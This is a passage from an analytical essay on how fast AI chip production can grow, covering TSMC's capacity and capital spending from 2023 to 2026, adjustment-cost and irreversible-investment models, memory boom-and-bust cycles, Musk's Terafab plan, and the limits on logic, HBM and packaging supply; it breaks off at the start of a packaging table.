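Most countries in the munitions data raised output by 20 to 45% a year, and the United States reached 80% from a low starting point. These wartime governments badly needed to produce more, and they could refit car factories and other plants to make weapons. Few factories could be refitted to make leading-edge chips. TSMC can turn a 5 nm line into a 3 nm line, but this mostly moves capacity from one product to another. Davidson therefore took only 20 to 30% from this comparison.

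For fabs, he assumed that the industry doubles its capacity in the time it takes to build one, with each existing fab helping to set up one new fab and train its staff. He thought this was aggressive, but construction time doesn't limit the growth rate. If an industry with 20 fabs starts another 40 and finishes them all in three years, its capacity triples, which is a continuous growth rate of 37% a year. The number of fabs it can start depends on tools, workers and money, while construction time determines how long it takes to get the first extra chip.

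Davidson wrote that the question deserved much more attention than he had given it. His range comes from rough comparisons, and only the wartime one involves an all-out effort. The years since 2023 provide a better test than he had, because demand for AI chips has exceeded what TSMC can make.

### What happened from 2023 to 2026

The growth rate depends heavily on what is counted. The fastest-growing figures below measure sales, or a process that is only just starting up.

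| Measure | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity at 7 nm and below, projected by SEMI | 14% | 13% | 5.3 years |
| TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity, 2022 to 2027 | 25% | 22% | 3.1 years |
| TSMC's total sales, early 2024 to early 2026 | 38% | 32% | 2.2 years |
| TSMC's high-performance computing sales, same period | 59% | 46% | 1.5 years |
| TSMC's 2 nm capacity, 2026 to 2028 | 70% | 53% | 1.3 years |

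TSMC's sales of high-performance computing chips, which include both AI chips and ordinary computer processors, rose from about $8.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $21.9 billion two years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* (2026). Sales rose partly because these chips took a larger share of TSMC's business.

The two TSMC capacity figures are closer to what Davidson wanted to measure. An analyst on TSMC's July call quoted them from a chart the company had shown earlier in the year, and Wei replied that the numbers were now bigger. Combining 3 nm and 5 nm avoids counting converted tools as new capacity. The resulting continuous rate of 22% matches Davidson's central estimate almost exactly.

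Over two years, growth at that rate raises capacity by 56%, while TSMC's total sales rose by 90%. Sales per unit of capacity therefore rose by about a fifth. Newer wafers sell for more, fabs ran closer to full, and TSMC may have raised prices, but the company doesn't publish enough to separate these effects. The comparison is rough because the sales figure includes older chips and packaging, but it shows that sales can grow much faster than production.

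Prices could distort the figures much more if buyers were scrambling for chips. Wei said that TSMC doesn't suddenly raise its prices fourfold or fivefold, because its customers might not survive it. If a less patient supplier did so, its revenue could quadruple even if it made no more wafers.

The 2 nm figure is also less dramatic than it looks, because a new process always grows quickly from a small base, and 2 nm provided only 3% of TSMC's wafer sales in the second quarter of 2026. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese news site's summary of the October call, reports that TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. If 2 nm capacity began the year at a tenth of 3 nm and 5 nm capacity combined, doubling it would increase TSMC's total leading-edge capacity by only about 9%.

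If each dollar buys as much capacity as before, TSMC's record 2026 budget would raise its capacity growth from 25% a year to between 28 and 30%, or a doubling in about 2.7 years. More expensive tools would reduce that gain. The budget is 78 to 90% larger than average spending from 2023 to 2025, but most of the increase is needed just to keep capacity growing at 25% a year. Steady growth requires larger additions each year, and in 2026 TSMC would have to add about 56% more capacity than it did on average in those years.

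Analysts expect spending to keep rising. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs predicting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. By the same method, $90 billion would support growth of about 34% a year, still below the top of Davidson's range.

His estimate has therefore held up well for the world's leading foundry. It may be too high for the whole industry, given SEMI's projection of 14%. It could also be too low for a true "wake up", since TSMC still spends only about a third of its sales on expansion. The AI boom is only beginning to affect production, because most of the capacity that opened between 2023 and 2026 came from decisions made before it, and fabs ordered in 2026 won't all reach full output until 2029 to 2031.

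### The price of expanding quickly

Buyers in a hurry have to pay more. Toolmakers add shifts, suppliers use less efficient plants, and builders compete for the same electricians. Economists call the extra expense an *adjustment cost*. In *GATE*, Epoch AI includes it in the cost of adding to the world's stock of computing power:

total spending = Q / (χaH) × [(1 + aiH/Q)^χ − 1]

Here Q is the existing stock and H is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys at ordinary prices. Yearly investment valued at those prices is i, so iH/Q is the amount added each year as a fraction of the existing stock. The timescale a, in years, determines how soon fast growth becomes expensive, and the exponent χ determines how steeply the cost then rises. Epoch AI sets a at two years and χ at 4 for computing power. It sets χ at 2 for ordinary capital, such as office buildings and general machinery.

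To double the existing stock in one year at a steady rate, buyers would have to expand it at a continuous rate of 0.69 per year. Multiplying that rate by the two-year timescale and adding 1 gives 2.39. Raising this to the fourth power gives 32.4, and subtracting 1 leaves 31.4. Dividing by 4 × 2 × 0.69, or 5.55, gives a price 5.7 times the ordinary one. Doubling in four years would require a rate of only 0.17, and the same steps give a price about 1.65 times the ordinary one.

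| Cost of adding $100 billion of capital | In four years | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 2 | $117 billion | $169 billion |
| Exponent of 4 | $165 billion | $567 billion |

Both rows use a two-year timescale. Doubling in one year costs 1.44 times as much as doubling in four years if the exponent is 2, and about 3.4 times as much if the exponent is 4.

These figures leave out replacement chips. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and the replacements have to come from the same suppliers. Including them raises the price to about 3.5 times the ordinary price for a four-year doubling and 9.9 times for a one-year doubling.

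The formula helps show why a moderate speed-up might be affordable when a very large one isn't, but the numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI chose an exponent of 4 because the AI chip supply chain is hard to expand, and did not estimate it from past price rises. It considers anything from 3 to 5 reasonable. It bases the two-year timescale on VerWey's construction times, which leave out the ramp. With a four-year timescale, the top of Epoch AI's range, a one-year doubling costs 18 times the ordinary price even without replacements.

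The formula also sets no minimum time for expansion, so it implies that buyers can always expand faster by spending more. In reality, a production run takes months at any price. The formula could therefore be roughly right about expansion over several years but greatly overestimate it in the first year.

### Whether richer buyers or robots could build faster

TSMC has to earn a profit on each fab, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what a buyer with trillions of dollars could achieve. If AI made each chip far more valuable, paying five times the ordinary price might be worthwhile. Such a buyer could order machines years in advance, pay suppliers to keep spare factories, and build several fabs before knowing which it would need.

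The expansion in 2026 suggests that money can at least increase the number of fabs under construction. Shanghai Metals Market reports that TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 at once, up from four or five in the past. Twenty leading-edge fabs at $25 billion each would cost $500 billion, or about eight years of TSMC's spending at the 2026 rate. Some of the 20 are cheaper packaging plants and the budget is rising, but TSMC will probably still fill many of the buildings gradually. Capacity will therefore grow less in the next few years than the number of building sites implies.

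There is less sign that money makes each fab quicker to finish. Wei said in both April and July that there are no shortcuts. 张 reports that the second Arizona fab was slightly ahead of schedule in October, but by months at most. TSMC has a strong reason to build quickly. Wei describes the gap between demand and supply as very big, and a packaging shortage is already limiting its customers' growth. Still, TSMC isn't putting speed ahead of profit in its spending.

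Elon Musk's plan for a large new chip factory, Terafab, is a more direct test of what a rich newcomer can do. Asked about it in April, Wei repeated his timetable for building and ramping a fab. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory. The talks had not produced a deal, but they suggest that a newcomer with plenty of money may still want an experienced operator, and that TSMC might welcome someone else's building.

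Robots could also help by adding workers. If they cut the time to build a fab from 30 months to 15 but the ramp still took 18 months, the total would fall from 48 months to 33. To shorten the ramp too, AI would have to find the causes of failed chips using fewer production runs. Robots would also have to work at ASML, Zeiss and many smaller suppliers, or the new fabs would stand empty until their tools arrived. If robots could do all that work and also build more robots, as in the chip production loop, today's shortage of experienced staff would be a poor guide to the eventual growth rate.

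The best evidence would be how long fabs started after 2026 take to go from the start of construction to full output, especially fabs whose customers pay extra for speed. If that time falls below 18 months, money or automation has removed the main delay. If it stays at three to five years while the number of fabs rises several times over, production could still double quickly in the 2030s, but most of the chips needed to meet a sudden rise in demand would arrive years later. Yearly EUV deliveries would give an earlier sign, because chipmakers have to install the machines before a new fab can reach full output.

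## Why chipmakers add capacity years after demand rises

Construction starts only after a chipmaker decides to build, and the decision can take as long as the building. The *investment lag* is the time between a rise in demand and the output of the capacity built to meet it. It has four parts:

1. The chipmaker notices that demand has risen.
2. It becomes convinced that the rise will last.
3. It commits money by choosing a site, signing contracts and ordering tools.
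4. It builds the fab and ramps it up.

The parts can overlap, for instance when a chipmaker puts up a building before it has decided to buy the tools.

Foundries have trouble judging demand because they are several steps away from the people who use their chips. A foundry gets orders from chip designers, who get orders from cloud companies, who are guessing how much AI their customers will buy. During a shortage, buyers also tend to order more than they need in the hope of receiving enough, and then cancel the rest. If orders rise by 50%, the foundry can't immediately tell how much of the increase is real demand.

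### Why waiting can be rational

A chipmaker with too many fabs can't sell them as easily as an airline can sell surplus planes, because only a handful of companies could run a leading-edge fab, and in a slump those companies would have idle fabs of their own. Economists call this kind of investment *irreversible*.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can invest now or later has an option, much like an investor with the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The company gives up that option when it builds. It should therefore build now only if it expects to earn more than it would by waiting for better information.

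Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and earns $30 billion over its life if demand lasts, or $12 billion if it doesn't, all in today's money. If p is the chance that demand lasts, the fab's expected earnings in billions are 30p + 12(1 − p). The chipmaker breaks even on average when p is 8/18, or about 44%, and loses money on average when p is lower.

This calculation compares building now with never building, but the chipmaker could also wait a year and build only if demand holds up. Suppose waiting would reduce the profit from $10 billion to $7 billion if demand lasts. If there is a 60% chance that it lasts, building now earns $2.8 billion on average, while waiting earns $4.2 billion (60% of $7 billion). So the chipmaker should wait, even though building now is better than never building.

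In general, if a year's wait would settle the question, building now is better when

p > D / (D + L)

where D is the loss on the fab if demand fades and L is the cost of delay if demand lasts. In the example, D is $8 billion and L is $3 billion, so the chipmaker should build now only if it is at least 73% sure that demand will last. If the wait would provide only a hint, the required confidence would be lower, but still above 44%.

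The fab's profit in a lasting boom enters the formula only through the cost of delay. Reducing what a chipmaker would lose if AI disappoints may therefore do more to make it build sooner than telling it that AI might one day be worth trillions.

Competition makes waiting more expensive. If customers who can't get chips go to a rival and stay there, L might be $10 billion rather than $3 billion, and 44% confidence would be enough. TSMC can wait longer than most companies because its customers have few other places to go. Memory makers have less room to wait because their buyers can switch suppliers more easily.

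### How a shortage becomes a glut

The memory industry has long alternated between building too much capacity and too little. Annual figures from the trade association SIA show how far memory sales have swung.

| Year | World memory sales |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $124 billion |
| 2018 | $158 billion |
| 2019 | $106 billion |
| 2021 | $154 billion |
| 2023 | $92 billion |
| 2024 | $165 billion |

Prices account for most of these swings, since memory makers can't change their output quickly. In a shortage, prices rise and every maker has a reason to expand. Their new capacity arrives at about the same time, often after demand has cooled, and prices collapse. If four companies each see that the world needs 20% more memory and each add that full amount, together they add four times the extra memory buyers need.

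A glut can also lead to the next shortage. In October 2022, as prices fell, SK hynix announced it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. SK hynix, Micron and Samsung's chip division all lost money in 2023. Sales nearly doubled in 2024, and by 2026 memory was scarce again.

The lag can cause a severe shortage even if nobody panics. This could happen if demand growth jumped from 15% to 60% a year after the industry had already planned its next three years of capacity around the old rate.

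| Year | Demand | Capacity | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 160 | 115 | 72% |
| 2 | 256 | 132 | 52% |
| 3 | 410 | 152 | 37% |

By the third year, capacity is 52% larger than at the start but meets only 37% of demand. Higher prices would drive some buyers away before then, so the shortage would show up partly as unmet orders and partly as expensive chips.

Now suppose chipmakers plan for the fourth year by assuming that demand will keep growing at 60%, so they aim for a capacity of 655. If demand growth falls back to 15% that year, they need only 471 and have built 39% too much. The real overshoot would probably be smaller and arrive later, because toolmakers could hardly supply an industry that wanted to quadruple its capacity in a year.

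### The AI boom from 2022 to 2028

SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* dates the start of the AI buildout to late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. TSMC's capital expenditure was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI developers rushed to buy chips, and it didn't pass its previous peak until 2025.

The signs were much less clear at the time. TSMC's sales fell by about 9% in 2023 because people were buying fewer phones and computers. Spending by the large cloud companies was no more encouraging. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

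| Year | Combined capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 (company and analyst forecasts) | $755 billion |

These companies were already moving money towards AI in 2023, but their total spending fell slightly. A foundry that relied on the total would have seen nothing unusual until 2024.

TSMC had also just seen a boom fade. During the COVID-19 pandemic, households and offices under lockdown were buying computers and other devices. Wang's *TSMC to double its capacity expansion* reported that the company planned to roughly double the pace of its expansion over three years. Much of the demand for devices disappeared when the lockdowns ended.

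By 2025, TSMC's C.C. Wei no longer doubted that AI demand was real. At his first shareholders' meeting as chairman, he said that demand far exceeded supply and that the company's only fear was a global downturn, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Chairman Gives Optimistic Outlook Amid Global Uncertainty*. In November, he said that demand was three times TSMC's capacity, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 2-nm Boost in Taiwan with Three New Fabs* (2025). That is close to the shortage in the example above, but it is an executive's remark, and his customers had good reason to exaggerate their needs.

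Wccftech's *TSMC Is the De Facto Brake on the AI Buildout* reports that before TSMC set its 2026 budget, Wei also looked into the cloud companies' financial commitments himself to check whether they could pay for those orders. In January 2026, he told investors that he had asked the cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for their data centres. They replied that they had started work on power five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

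Even then, TSMC underestimated how much equipment it would need. 聯合新聞網's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026) reports figures that Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave at the Semicon Taiwan trade show in September. The number of tools TSMC expected to buy for 2026 rose to 1.5 times its end-of-2025 forecast within a quarter, and to 1.9 times by July.

TSMC's capital budget grew by only about 15%, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) points out. Taipei Times (2026) mistakenly presented the 90% increase in TSMC's tool forecast as a rise in the budget. TSMC hasn't explained why the forecast rose so much more than the budget. It may expect to pay for many of the tools after 2026, need more of the cheaper kinds, or be unable to get all the tools it wants. The budget is the better guide to what TSMC will install in 2026,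 while the tool forecast shows how quickly the company's view of demand changed.

TSMC's rate of building also rose less than its number of building sites. In 2025 and 2026 it built at only about twice its average pace over the previous seven years, according to *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026).

TSMC's new 3 nm fabs in Tainan and Arizona are due in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The last will open more than five years after the boom began. Construction accounts for perhaps half of that time, and TSMC spent most of the rest deciding how much to build.

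A company can hold back a fab even after choosing a site, as TSMC did in Arizona. EnkiAI's *TSMC Semiconductor Capacity, 15% Price Hike on 3 nm Chips* reports that the start date slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and attributes the delay to talks over government incentives and to market conditions. EnkiAI is a vendor's blog and doesn't prove the cause, but the delay fits a period when AI demand was rising and TSMC's other markets were weak.

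In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44%, but Wei said the company was being prudent in planning for 2027. According to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), he was worried that expensive components and an uncertain economy would hurt sales of consumer devices.

### Whether TSMC was too cautious

Stratechery blames the shortage on TSMC's failure to invest more earlier in the decade and calls the company a brake on the AI buildout. On this view, TSMC had the money and the industry's best information about demand, and its hesitation is now hurting its customers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) summarises a similar criticism from SemiAnalysis, which expected the shortage to last at least another two years because TSMC still had to build and equip new cleanrooms.

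TSMC's best defence for adding capacity slowly is that its risk lasts longer than its customers' risk. A cloud company that loses confidence in AI can stop ordering chips within a year or so, but the foundry that expanded to make those chips still has a fab it hoped to run for decades.

The risk is also large. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology companies could go bankrupt unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Investment by the five companies is on course to reach about 2.4% of US economic output in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because some of the companies' spending is outside the United States and some is unrelated to AI.

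By one calculation, the investment planned through 2027 makes sense only if AI becomes about 2.7 times as productive. The calculation assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, so the figure shows how much success they are counting on but isn't evidence that they will achieve it.

The following two years are even less certain. In their model, each has a 50% chance of bringing another jump of the same size, a figure they chose to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate from data. The chance of no further jump is then 25%, and the extra economic growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points. A foundry deciding how much capacity to build could therefore misjudge demand by a wide margin in either direction.

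TSMC's choice can be sensible for TSMC but too cautious for everyone else. In the earlier example, a year's delay cost the chipmaker $3 billion. If it also cost its customers $10 billion in lost business, L for the whole supply chain would be $13 billion. Building now would then be best for the chain at any chance above 38%, but the chipmaker would still wait until it was 73% sure.

TSMC has also done well during shortages, keeping 66.4% of its sales as gross profit in the third quarter of 2026. It could still have expanded sooner. Its caution is easy to defend in 2023, when its sales and its largest customers' spending were both falling, but harder to defend from late 2024, when those customers' spending had risen by half in a year. If TSMC had budgeted roughly as much for 2025 as it did for 2026, some of the fabs due in 2028 might have opened in 2027.

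### Contracts, prepayments and subsidies

Customers can persuade a chipmaker to build sooner by taking on some of its risk. Suppose they promise to pay $5 billion if demand fades. The chipmaker's possible loss falls from $8 billion to $3 billion, so it needs to be only 50% sure that demand will last before it builds, instead of 73%.

Such a promise is worth less because an AI company that signs a long contract may fail in the same slump the contract is meant to cover. If there is only a 60% chance that it could pay, the promise is worth $3 billion, and the chipmaker needs to be about 63% sure. A prepayment solves this problem because the chipmaker already has the money. It also shows how serious the customer's demand is. MediaTek, which designs chips for phones and AI, has asked TSMC for more capacity from 2027 to 2029, according to Taipei Times, but a request is weaker evidence of demand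 than a deposit because it commits much less money.

In 2012, three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy a combined 23% of the company and contribute about €1.4 billion to its research, partly to speed up EUV lithography. The money reduced ASML's risk, but the EUV machines still took years to perfect, and chipmakers didn't use them in volume production until around 2019.

A contract with TSMC may also do little for the smaller companies that supply it. Hou has said that money can speed up expansion only so much, partly because construction workers are in short supply and toolmakers can't double their output overnight, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上*. Makers of *substrates*, the boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of a computer, depend on small and medium-sized Japanese companies for tools and materials. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand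 Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reports that the chairman of Unimicron, a substrate maker, said the company had held more than a dozen in-depth meetings with customers and these suppliers over 18 months. Each supplier has to decide whether to risk its own money on a boom that might end, and a small company is less able than TSMC to survive a bad investment.

Governments can reduce the risk with subsidies. In February 2024, Japan announced another ¥732 billion ($4.86 billion) for TSMC's expansion on Kyushu, according to a TechPowerUp report citing Nikkei Asia. In the example, a $5 billion grant affects the timing as much as a $5 billion guarantee. But the government pays the grant whether or not demand lasts, and pays out on the guarantee only if it doesn't. If demand has a 60% chance of lasting, the guarantee costs $2 billion on average.

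Subsidies don't guarantee customers. Japan has also backed Rapidus, a new company that wants to make 2 nm chips. By July 2026, Rapidus had a working EUV machine and a prototype, but no customer had committed to large orders, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Negotiating a subsidy can even lengthen the lag if a company delays construction until it knows how much it will receive.

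### Musk's plan to build his own fab

A customer that builds its own fab doesn't have to convince a chipmaker that its demand will last. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX that he announced in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*, he said existing chipmakers were expanding too slowly for his companies' plans in AI, robotics and space. He estimated that the world's yearly output of AI chips used about 20 gigawatts of power, about 2% of what his companies would eventually need.

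Musk has more reason to hurry than TSMC. If TSMC waits, it loses the profit on some chips, while Musk's companies, if they can't get those chips, also lose the robots and satellites that would have used them. But he could lose more if demand fades, since a new chipmaker would probably start with low yields and would have few outside customers to fill its fab.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that Musk expects a test chip from the project's research fab in Austin around the second quarter of 2027. He is aiming for volume production at the main site, also in Texas, in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, using an Intel process. He called the dates very aggressive and said they had "big error bars".

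Even if Terafab meets this target, volume production will start about two and a half years after the announcement. That is within Wei's range for building an ordinary fab. To keep to Musk's schedule, a newcomer would have to build about as fast as TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, and start volume production almost as soon as the fab is ready.

Late tool deliveries could delay Terafab. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thinks a new customer would probably wait a couple of years for an EUV machine (Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*). Musk says that ASML and other suppliers have agreed to deliver early, and according to unofficial reports, the first EUV machine will arrive in mid-2027. If ASML moves Terafab up the queue without building more machines, another chipmaker will wait longer and the world's total chip output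 will not rise.

Terafab has told equipment suppliers that its long-term goal is to process about 1 million wafers a month by 2032, including 700,000 for memory, according to a Nikkei report relayed by *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). That is almost as much as TSMC's six largest fabs can process today. The initial investment is $16.8 billion, less than the estimated cost of a single leading-edge fab. Suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand, according to *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026).

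TSMC's talks with Terafab might lead to new capacity sooner, but Wei's condition is that TSMC run any fab it uses, while Musk wants Terafab to operate the site and says TSMC could only sublease space. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* suggests that TSMC could lease and run its own production lines there, but notes that this would be very complicated if Terafab uses Intel's technology in the same complex.

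Terafab could also affect supply by making TSMC less willing to wait. According to 张, Wei told investors in October that TSMC didn't intend to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. Chief executives often talk this way, and TSMC left its budget unchanged that day. Still, TSMC would lose more by delaying if it had a rival with its own fabs, so it would need less confidence before building.

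The next glut is most likely to be in memory. Makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were earning even higher gross margins than TSMC in late 2026, and high margins have often led them to expand at the same time. Terafab's target of 700,000 memory wafers a month would add roughly as much memory capacity as Samsung has.

A glut would hurt chipmakers but could speed up a takeoff that began during one. If a fifth of the right kinds of fabs were idle, chipmakers could raise output by a quarter without building anything, in the three to five months it takes to make an advanced wafer. If a takeoff began during a shortage, no fabs would be idle, and chipmakers would need years to build new ones.

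## A young AI chip business inside a mature industry

AI chips are a new business that depends on a much older one. Muireall's essay can therefore be right that the chip industry is about as mature as any, and the shortages of 2026 can still be a sign that immaturity slows hardware.

The AI chip business shows several signs of youth:

- **Demand is hard to forecast.** Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* treats orders for 2026 as fairly safe. It warns that 2027 and 2028 could turn out very differently if data centres earn too little, can't get electricity, or need fewer chips because AI becomes more efficient.
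- **Designs change quickly.** NVIDIA's B300 processor carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the earlier H200.
- **Few companies make its specialised parts.** SK hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029*.

The wider chip industry sells far more units than the AI chip business. Deloitte estimates that the industry sold 1.05 trillion chips in 2025, and expects AI chips to bring in about half of industry revenue in 2026 from fewer than 20 million units. (Deloitte puts this at roughly 0.2% of all chips, but its own figures give about 0.002%.) Industry revenue rose 22% in 2025, while shipments of silicon wafers rose only 5.4%.

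The industry also has little spare capacity. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other fabs.

Based on these figures, the AI chip business's youth may, if anything, speed up hardware growth for the first few years, because a small business inside a large industry can grow by taking over existing factories. These sources contain no claim that youth makes hardware slow.

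### Taking factory space from phones

In 2025, AI chips still used little of the world's most advanced capacity for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the wafers made on 3 to 5 nm processes. Phones, computers and networking equipment used much of the rest. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding other buyers, without waiting for a new fab.

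AI chip companies can afford to bid high for logic wafers because logic is a small share of their component costs. Epoch AI estimates that share at 13 to 14%, so doubling the price of logic wafers would raise total component costs by only about a seventh.

TSMC also has reasons to favour AI customers. SemiAnalysis notes that AI processors sell for more because they are larger and need more complex packaging, and that phone sales have little room to grow.

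The competition became much more direct in 2026, when all the main families of AI processors began moving to TSMC's 3 nm node, which had mostly been used for phone and computer chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would use just under 60% of the node's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the conventional processors and networking chips in AI systems, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%.

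Phones are the most likely source of extra wafers. SemiAnalysis expected phone chips to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. If TSMC gave a quarter of those to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of NVIDIA's Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s.

AI also reduces demand for phones by making memory more expensive. In February 2026, the research firm Gartner predicted that phone shipments would fall 8.4% that year and computer shipments 10.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. When phone makers need fewer logic wafers, TSMC can use the freed capacity to make wafers for AI companies.

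Some phone chips are moving to 2 nm instead, but *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) reports a shortage there too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September TSMC was still short of both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity, even as Amazon's chip unit obtained more 3 nm wafers.

### Why this growth runs out

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the effect fades. Suppose 3 nm output starts at 100 wafers in 2026 and grows 14% a year, the rate SEMI projected for overall leading-edge capacity. AI's share follows SemiAnalysis's estimates, rounded to 60% and 86%, and then rises to 100%.

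| Year | All 3 nm wafers | AI's share | AI wafers | Growth in AI wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60% | 60 | – |
| 2027 | 114 | 86% | 98 | 63% |
| 2028 | 130 | 100% | 130 | 33% |
| 2029 | 148 | 100% | 148 | 14% |

AI wafer production grows by 63% in the first year, though the fabs' total output grows by only 14%. In the second year it can grow by at most 33%, and only if every other customer leaves. After that, it can grow no faster than the node's total output.

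The 3 nm node has been growing much faster than 14%. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 1.28 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, roughly 80% more than in 2024. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. That is well above the monthly average of about 133,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for late 2025.

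Some of this growth also comes at the expense of 5 nm capacity, since TSMC has been converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm. If the node grew by 30% a year, the three growth rates in the table would be 86%, 51% and 30%. AI would have more wafers, but its growth rate would still fall by well over half in two years.

AI companies can also use processes other than 3 nm. Blackwell processors use an older 4 nm process, and parts of AMD's next AI chip will use 2 nm. Suppose AI started with 12% of all leading-edge wafers in 2025 and doubled its use every year, while total capacity grew by 25% a year. Its share would reach 49% in 2028 and 79% in 2029, and in 2030 it would need more wafers than the industry could make. AI companies could therefore keep borrowing leading-edge logic capacity from the rest of the industry until the end of the decade, even if they run out of 3 nm capacity to borrow sooner. But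 they would also need enough memory and packaging for all those processors.

### Memory has less room

AI chip designers can take much less HBM and advanced packaging capacity from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. They did gain some HBM when American export controls stopped sales to China, but that was a one-time gain. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks, worth roughly $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

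Memory makers can still produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory, but SemiAnalysis estimates that each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory. This could rise to nearly four times with the next generation, HBM4. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits demanded in 2026, which would take about 22% of the wafers at three times the capacity per bit.

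Suppose HBM starts with 22 of every 100 memory wafers and its output doubles each year, while total capacity grows by 14%.

| Year | All memory wafers | Needed for HBM | Left for ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 22 | 78 |
| 1 | 114 | 44 | 70 |
| 2 | 130 | 88 | 42 |
| 3 | 148 | 176 | None |

The first doubling takes about a tenth of the wafers used for ordinary memory. After the second, almost half are gone, which leaves too few for a third doubling. Ordinary memory also goes into AI servers, so the real limit would come earlier.

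If sales of phones and computers fell, memory makers could switch some wafers to HBM, but each wafer yields only about a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Used for HBM, the same wafers would meet roughly a quarter of that demand. SemiAnalysis expected shipments to fall by only 10 to 15%.

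Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Ordinary memory became so expensive that by early 2026 it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so. AI companies may therefore have to pay more for HBM long before makers run out of ordinary-memory wafers to convert.

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to an August 2026 Reuters report in The Korea Times, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*. In March, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent company, said that memory wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding more would take at least four or five years.

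Both men have an interest in saying this, because customers who fear a long shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. But the opening dates of new plants support their claim for roughly the next two years. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's next memory fab should come online by 2028 and that Micron's new HBM plant in Japan won't start production until 2028. SK hynix doesn't expect volume production at its Indiana packaging plant until the third quarter of 2029. Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that the company has also signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

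The forecast for 2029 and 2030 is less certain because it depends more on demand. SK hynix's shares fell by just over half between their mid-year peak and late October, partly because investors feared AI spending would slow.

### Packaging has grown faster

Packaging has been easier to expand. Epoch AI collected analysts' estimates of how many wafers a month TSMC could package with CoWoS.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth from the year before, using midpoints |
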